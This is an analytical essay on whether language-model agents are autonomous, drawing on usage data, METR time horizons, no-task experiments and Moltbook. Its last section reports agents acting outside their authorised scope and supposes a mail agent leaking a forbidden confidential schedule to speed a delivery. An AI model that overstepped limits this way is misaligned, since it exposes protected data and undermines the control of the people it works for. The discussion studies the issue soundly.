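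The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The percentile didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of the rise.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving every action. They may also have been giving Claude harder work, which would need more correction.

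Among the sampled tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, since Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement.

### How long a task would take a person

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known figure in this area, the *50% time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. People often mistake it for the length of an unsupervised run.

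METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If t is the human time, h the horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the curve can take the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

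METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks it can complete, not how long it can act by itself. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the 12-hour figure is safer to quote. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the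 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

The horizons are less exact than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the rate at which horizons double by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show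 agents managing far shorter tasks in real work. METR also reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

Anthropic compared its own results with METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours of human working time. It warned that the two are not directly comparable, but took them together as a sign that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because an agent seven times as fast as a person could finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, close to the longest turns Anthropic recorded.

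### A vacuum cleaner and a prisoner

A simple robot vacuum cleaner might leave its dock at nine every morning, drive until it hits something, turn by a random angle and drive on, then return when its battery runs low. If the dock also empties its dustbin, the robot can run all summer while its owners are abroad. The owners have no part in its work, so it belongs near the top of a scale based on the user's role, although Feng and colleagues also expect an agent at level 5 to plan. Its time horizon would be short, because it repeats one small job about ninety times. It would clean as usual even if builders were coming that day to tear up the floor, because its routine doesn't include checking whether the floor needs cleaning.

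The robot has internal state in its clock and battery, and its random turns make its path hard to predict. But the manufacturer wrote the rule, and the robot can't change that rule or question its purpose.

Conversely, a prisoner under constant watch can still govern himself. A guard follows him on camera, and other people decide when he eats and when the lights go out. When an interrogator offers him early release for naming a friend, he thinks about his family, the friend and what he would think of himself afterwards, and he says no. He made this decision himself, even though the guards can keep him from acting on many of his decisions.

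Prison does reduce his self-governance, but it does so because the locked door leaves him few choices, not because the camera watches him. If the guards switched off the camera, he would be unsupervised but no better able to direct his life, whereas if they unlocked the door, he could go where he liked even with the camera on. Surveillance can still change what a person does, especially if he expects punishment, and years of it might change what he values. We would have to look for those effects on his self-governance separately, because we cannot infer them from the number of hours he is watched.

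### What the engineering sense is good for

Unsupervised operation is much easier to observe than self-governance. A log shows when the user last typed and which actions she approved. Two engineers can agree on those facts without agreeing on what a self is or where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment.

The amount of supervision also matters for safety. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious error at each step, and no error corrects itself. The chance that it completes 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a person reliably checks the work every ten steps, an error can spoil at most ten steps before the person finds it. This calculation is the same whether the agent follows a fixed rule or sets its own goals, so a safety engineer doesn't have to decide which kind it is.

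Supervision also affects who is responsible. If a user approved an agent's payment, we know who could have refused it, but if nobody had to approve it, we should ask who decided to let the agent spend money alone. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. A developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

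An agent's level of autonomy alone is still a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a user to click "approve" first. If the user approves everything, the two are about equally risky. In Anthropic's data, agents that automatically sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk.

### What a high score leaves out

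Nobody would conclude from that 7.6 that a reminder program governs itself. The conclusion is no better justified, though more tempting, for an agent that works for 45 minutes, writes a program and fixes its own mistakes. The agent may have chosen every step, which Castelfranchi calls executive autonomy. But the user asked for the program, and we can't tell from the time the agent took to write it whether it has any standard by which it could have refused the job.

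On the five-level scale, a developer can move an agent from level 4 to level 5 by removing the approval button and the other ways for a user to step in. This does not change the agent's model, memory or goals, so the higher level does not mean that the agent is better at governing itself. Anthropic accordingly treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together.

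Confusing the two senses can also shift blame. A company that calls its agent autonomous may seem to mean that the agent is responsible for what it does. In the engineering sense, the word means only that the company chose to let the agent work alone, which is a reason to hold the company responsible.

A low score can also be misleading. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each question ends a turn, which shortens the measured run. Anthropic describes this as Claude limiting its own autonomy, but concedes in a footnote that asking is in a sense a form of agency. Similarly, a trainee surgeon who sends for a senior colleague because something looks wrong is using her own judgement, even though doing so shortens the time she works unsupervised.

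## Whether language-model agents govern themselves

A *language-model agent*, such as Claude Code, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so its outputs become actions and the results become new input. Whether such an agent governs itself depends on the model, the loop around it, the files it keeps and whatever starts it running. Most arguments about the question focus on the model, which does very little alone.

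### From one token to a loop

Given a text, a language model computes how likely each possible *token*, a word or part of a word, is to come next. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) illustrates how a model learns to do this, using the unfinished sentence "Elephants don't play". At first, the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, are random, so it may give the highest probability to "purple". Training compares this guess with the right word, "chess", and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. GPT-3, a model from 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens of text. Developers then usually train a model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

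Choosing one token is reactive in the strict sense. If x is the text and f is the rule that the weights determine, then

probabilities of the next token = f(x)

and a program picks a token at random with these probabilities. To write a whole reply, the program adds the token to the text and runs the model again, so the growing text acts as a memory until the reply ends. Nothing then carries over to the next call. Two people who send the same text have the same chance of getting any particular reply, whatever the model has just written for someone else. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

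An agent program supplies the notes. It keeps a record, s, of what has happened so far and gives it to the model along with each new input:

a(t) = f(x(t), s(t))

s(t+1) = s(t) + x(t) + a(t)

The plus signs mean that the program appends text to the record. The program may also shorten records that grow too long, and the agent can save notes in files that last from one session to the next. The rule f is the same at every call, but the loop as a whole has internal state.

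### An agent that checks the mail

Suppose a small company has an agent that checks its mailbox every half hour. A timer starts a program, which puts together a text from the company's instructions, the agent's notes and a command to check the mail. The model outputs a request to open the mailbox. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps until the model outputs a signal that it has finished.

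| Time | New in the mailbox | Notes from earlier sessions | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A supplier offers to deliver on Thursday | None | Finds Thursday full in the calendar, proposes Friday and makes a note of this |
| 9:30 | Nothing | Waiting to hear about Friday | Stops |
| 10:00 | "That's fine" | Waiting to hear about Friday | Puts the delivery in the calendar and deletes the note |

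If someone had deleted the note at 9:45, the same message at 10:00 might have led the agent to ask what was fine. The same input can produce different behaviour after different histories, so the agent has internal state.

However, that state is in a file. If the agent is only the model, the file is part of its environment, as the corridor was for the wall-following robot. It seems reasonable to count the file as part of the agent, since the agent writes it and depends on it. But the file is easy to tamper with. An employee who changes "Friday" to "Monday" in the note can change what the agent does at ten o'clock, unless the agent also checks its sent emails.

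### Timer, hunger and body clock

The timer looks least like self-governance. The company chose the half-hour interval, and if someone cancelled the timer, the agent would stop checking the mail. Researchers have run agents in much the same way on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a scheduler started each agent about every 20 minutes to follow a written list of seven steps, beginning with replies to comments. Each agent went through the list about 400 times in a week.

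Hunger also makes an animal act without an outside cue, but how soon a rat gets hungry again depends on how much it ate and how far it ran. Hunger starts the rat's search for food and fades when the rat eats, so it also indicates whether the search succeeded. The mailbox timer, by contrast, goes off at 10:30 even if the agent answered everything at 10:00, and regardless of whether the answers were good.

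A body clock is more like the timer. Many animals become active at about the same time each day, even in constant darkness, without having chosen that rhythm. So an unchosen schedule alone doesn't show that something else is in charge. But the animal's own cells build and maintain its clock. A frightened animal can also wake early, whereas the mailbox agent cannot start itself at 9:10 for an urgent delivery.

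Engineers can narrow this gap. *CORAL* (2026) describes agents that search for better solutions to a problem and receive prompts to reflect on their work. By default, one prompt follows every evaluation, another follows every tenth, and a third suggests a new direction when progress stalls. This third prompt resembles hunger more than a clock, because the agent's own results trigger it. The agents can also change the intervals or add prompts.

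The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) began an unsupervised session because its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody gave it a task, so it chose what to do from its built-in routines, under a policy that ruled out payments and publishing. The user's absence was still an external cue.

### Memory and individuality

An agent with lasting notes does fairly well on indirectness, the first of Boden's dimensions. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models in a loop for ten cycles at a time, with no task and with notes that persisted between cycles. One run of OpenAI's o3 began by exploring how ants find routes. In the third to fifth cycles, it worked out a search method that also marked routes to avoid. It analysed the method mathematically, wrote a program to test it, and in the last cycle worked through the program by hand and found four bugs. Someone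 who knew only the outside input to the last cycle could not have predicted any of this. The long tasks behind METR's time horizons also require an agent to keep track of what it has done.

*OpenLife* (2026) reports the kind of growing individuality that Boden expected, in six agents that posted on the chat platform Discord. In early April, what the agents wrote when nobody had messaged them was almost impossible to tell apart. The differences between agents peaked in mid-May and stayed well above the April level through June. In conversation, however, the agents continued to sound alike.

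### What agents do without a task

Self-generation is harder to judge. Training produced the rules in a model's weights without a programmer writing them, much as artificial evolution produced the wall-follower's rule. But people chose the training texts and the rewards, and people also write the instructions at the start of each session. Researchers can partly separate these influences by giving an agent no task and watching what it does.

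Szeider told each agent in its prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. In seven of the 18 runs the agent built projects, in four it experimented on itself, and in seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider had set randomness very low in every model where he could adjust it, which tends to make repeated runs alike. This cannot fully explain the consistency within models, since Grok 4, at the lowest setting, showed all three patterns.

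But Szeider's prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must choose what to explore, so an agent that explored was partly following instructions. An operator answered the agent's messages too. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human text, not to self-awareness.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) controlled the surroundings more strictly. They built four sets of files modelled on public-service work, such as dividing up a city budget or planning hospital staffing. The files changed only when the agent changed them, so no new event could prompt it to act. They ran ten models with three open-ended prompts, including "Do what you want", and one that asked for a summary of the files.

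| | Open-ended prompts | Request for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the main records | 96.9% of runs | 50.0% of runs |
| Agent produced something or set itself a task | 18.7% of runs | 86.0% of runs |

In most open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the limit of 50 turns or ran out of time. The agent used over a quarter of all turns in the experiment to reread files. In about a third of the open-ended runs, it wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no tool for requesting one, which may explain some of its apparent lack of initiative.

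Most of the models were small or old by the standards of 2026. In a later test, models were asked to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the problems built into the records in 87% of its runs, compared with 3.1% for nine other models. The lack of initiative in the main experiment may therefore be weak evidence about stronger models. In 35% of its runs, Sonnet also wrote something that contradicted the records, so its initiative was not always useful.

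*Is this machine playing?* (2026) presents evidence that agents given minimal direction can act in ways that resemble play and produce knowledge that agents can reuse. *OpenLife* found less initiative. Its agents mostly reacted to people at first, and later increasingly to one another. Their software's default instructions said "You have no independent goals", and the agents tended to stay silent when idle. The project made changes to encourage agents to initiate more activity themselves, but the extra activity did not become self-sustaining.

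### Tendencies and goals

A model's tendencies can be stable from one setting to another. When Kozachek and Srivastava compared their results with runs of the same ten models in a nearly empty folder, the models that produced most in one setting generally produced most in the other (a rank correlation of 0.79). Nothing in the prompts called for this difference between models, so it probably came from training. However, each model's rate changed with the wording of the prompt and between repeated runs.

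An agent can have a stable tendency without having a goal. Apertus, a small Swiss model, produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs, but in about half of them it wrote only boilerplate, such as a file containing little more than "hello world". This behavior resembles habit more than a preference for any particular result.

When the researchers asked for a summary, DeepSeek-V3 finished in three turns in one run, whereas Llama 3.1 rewrote its summary for all fifty turns. Both agents produced the file, so counting finished files would not distinguish them. But producing the file did not change what Llama did next, just as showing the wrong time does not change how a wind-up clock runs.

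### How far people steered the agents on Moltbook

Observers can also easily credit an agent with something a person told it to do. In Moltbook's first days, agents seemed to found a religion, invent a secret language and declare humanity obsolete. A security breach then revealed that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and that outsiders could post as any of them.

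Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' behaviour from their owners' by timing the posts. The software woke agents at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li expected agents left to themselves to post regularly and human interference to make the timing irregular. The measure was the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ average interval

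Intervals of 3, 4 and 5 hours between posts have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.2, and intervals of 1, 1 and 10 hours have a CoV of about 1.1. Li called accounts with a CoV below 0.5 autonomous and those with a CoV above 1 human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li traced six themes that had gone viral, including the religion, and found that none had begun with a clearly autonomous account.

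The classification has some support. After the breach, the site shut down and owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall, as we would expect if their owners were paying closer attention. But Li had no posts whose origin was known for certain, so the percentages are only as reliable as the assumption about timing.

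Even if that assumption holds, the measure detects only unsupervised operation. If an agent wakes every four hours and, with nobody interfering, posts on a random fraction p of these occasions, its CoV is √(1 − p). Posting a quarter of the time gives a CoV of 0.87, which counts as unclear. The agent would have to post more than three-quarters of the time to count as autonomous, so it loses the label by being selective about when to post. The tethered flies that turned spontaneously would probably count as human-influenced under Li's threshold, because random turning with a constant probability gives a CoV of about 1, and the flies had more long intervals than such turning would produce.

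An account that posts with perfect regularity may also be only following instructions its owner wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules in files that the agent reads, though some people give it more latitude than others. A high volume of posts may be a sign of automation, but it doesn't show who chose the message. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found a Moltbook account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes.

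### Whether an agent can change itself

Fixed weights limit reflection, the third of Boden's dimensions, but an agent may still be able to rewrite its notes, plans and tools. The mailbox agent might notice that little mail arrives after noon and, if it has access to the timer, start checking less often. That would be a selective change in light of a wider aim, handling the mail efficiently, though that aim is the company's.

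In one of Szeider's runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it began by reading its notes about itself. It responded to this failure by changing the experiment to predict only the general type of action it would take, but the failure also suggests that it had little insight into what it would do next.

Szeider also tested how models describe themselves. After ten cycles, he swapped in a different model and asked it to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10. The new model rated the history as its own, though another model had written it. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 across all the histories, and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 6.9. Grok 4 rated itself 1 after its own history but 9.3 after Sonnet's. These ratings are poor evidence about experience, but they show that an agent's account of itself can depend heavily on text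 that a different model wrote.

An agent can partly compensate for fixed weights by writing itself reminders. If a model tends to flatter people, a note telling it not to may help, much as a hot-tempered man might remind himself to wait before replying. But the tendency remains in the weights, and the flattery can return if someone deletes the note.

On the rough 0-to-3 scale used for Boden's examples, an agent with lasting notes might score 2 for indirectness, 1 for self-generation and 2 for reflection. The rat scored 2 for indirectness, 2 for self-generation and 1 for reflection. Neither ranks above the other, because the agent is better at examining and revising its plans, but its own experience has contributed less to the mechanisms that control it.

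### The enactive denial

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents. They set three conditions for autonomy: an agent must produce itself (individuality), its norms must come from what it needs to survive, and it must be the source of its behaviour by acting to suit those norms. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. They conclude that a language model fails the first two and only partly meets the third. Its texts have the structure of purposeful action because it learned from people who wrote with purposes.

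They call ChatGPT fundamentally reactive because it has no internal state and only responds to prompts. This is true of a single call, but the mailbox agent has internal state. They concede that feeding a model's outputs back to it can make it somewhat less reactive. A timer or message may still start every session, but an autonomous act, such as refusing to lend a car, can also have an outside cue, so the objection again depends on norms.

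Barandiaran and Almendros argue that models lack norms because a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to check. The o3 agent is a counterexample, since it found four bugs in its own program without being asked to look. Their deeper reason is that the standard of success came from outside the model, in the error that training reduced.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether its criteria come from the system itself. A reinforcement learner can judge a whole course of action by its results, but people choose the reward. Rafiee and Sutton think that language models fail on both questions, because they can't evaluate their outputs without outside signals. An agent that runs its program and reads the error message depends on an outside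 signal, but so did the fly that learned which turns brought heat, and the fly could still tell whether a turn had worked.

The question of criteria is harder for the mailbox agent. Part of the complaint about its criteria repeats the designer objection, and the parity reply applies here too. But the agent also does nothing to maintain itself, since none of its sessions repairs the server it runs on.

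However, Barandiaran and Almendros also allow that individuality can arise from a network of habits that sustains itself through what a person does. A long-running agent has a faint version of this, because its notes and actions shape each other. But unlike habits, which weaken without practice, the notes would survive a year without a session. The agent therefore fails the condition of self-production. Whether that rules out self-governance depends on the disputed link between self-maintenance and goals. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and whether software with tools could count as having a body.

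### Counting the whole loop as the agent

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a test for agency that does not require life or consciousness. In their account, an agent is something that can have things *up to* it. For example, it can be up to a cat whether to push a glass off a table, but not whether to shed hair. An agent's actions and the goals it forms must always depend on its own accessible history, its abilities and its surroundings, and its actions must affect these in turn. They judged that language models at the time were not yet agents, but suggested that combining a suitable agent architecture with modules for tasks such as scientific experiments might produce one.

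The mailbox agent may already meet much of this standard. It formed the goal of a Friday delivery because of what it found in the calendar, and it followed up because of its notes, although its overall job never changes. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single-celled organisms are agents in their sense, because they think their reactions depend on their kind and not on what each has learned. The bacterium, the enactive theorists' favourite example of an agent, therefore fails a standard that the mailbox agent might pass. This is because enactive theorists judge a system by whether it makes itself, while Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judge it by whether its individual past shapes what it does.

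Functional views count even more systems as agents, because they define an agent by how its inputs, internal states and outputs are related, whatever it is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros cite the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". For a functionalist, the natural candidate for the agent is the whole loop, since neither the model nor the notes could do the job alone. If the company replaced the model overnight, the agent's tone and habits might change, but it would probably still wait for news of the Friday delivery, because that instruction would be in the notes.

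Barandiaran and Almendros object that such views make agency too easy to attain, because not everything a system brings about is an action. If the wind pushes someone towards a bicycle, that person has not reached for it. A functionalist can answer that the mailbox agent would stop asking about Friday if a colleague cancelled the order, which is roughly how a rat passes a devaluation test. This is a good reason to call the loop an agent, but a weaker reason to say it governs itself. If the company changed one instruction from hurrying deliveries to delaying them, the same loop might pursue the opposite goal just as competently.

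The size of an agent's goal does not show whether the agent governs itself either. Pezzulo and Levin use the term *cognitive light cone* for the largest goal, in space and time, that a system can pursue. A bacterium's light cone covers the sugar around it, while a person's might include stable food prices over the next century. An agent that monitored a contract until 2040 would have a long light cone, but the company would have chosen the contract.

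Some standards come from training rather than from text that the company can edit. In *constitutional AI*, a training method that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles and then learns from the results. An agent trained this way might refuse to cheat the supplier even if the company told it to. It would then be autonomous from the company with respect to cheating, but its developer would still have written the principles.

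### Going beyond what people authorised

Agents can also depart from instructions in less welcome ways. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases of their agents acting outside the scope that people had authorised. When an agent breaks a rule, as Antigone did, it shows that the rule alone did not determine its action. This does not establish self-governance, because the agent may have been pursuing another goal that someone gave it or that it acquired in training.

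Suppose the company forbids the mailbox agent to share a confidential schedule, but the agent sends the schedule to the supplier to get a quicker answer. Sifakis distinguishes constraints that must hold continuously, such as avoiding collisions, from goals that a system can complete, such as parking. The mailbox agent violated a constraint to pursue its goal of arranging a delivery. People had set both the constraint and the goal, and the agent's training may have rewarded finishing tasks more reliably than obeying limits.

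Surroundings can also affect how often agents test their limits. With the same open-ended prompts, Kozachek and Srivastava's agents did so 0.87 times per run in the nearly empty folder and 0.34 times when they had records to read. In most of these cases, the agents only reasoned about software that the researchers had blocked. Stronger models with more tools could behave very differently.

To find out why the agent broke the rule, the company could change one goal at a time in a safe copy of the system. If the agent stopped sharing the schedule when a quick answer no longer mattered, it had been sharing it to help the delivery. If it kept sharing the schedule whatever the company asked for, the cause might be a tendency left by training or a simple fault. It would be better evidence that the agent had a standard of its own if it broke the rule only when that standard gave it a reason to.
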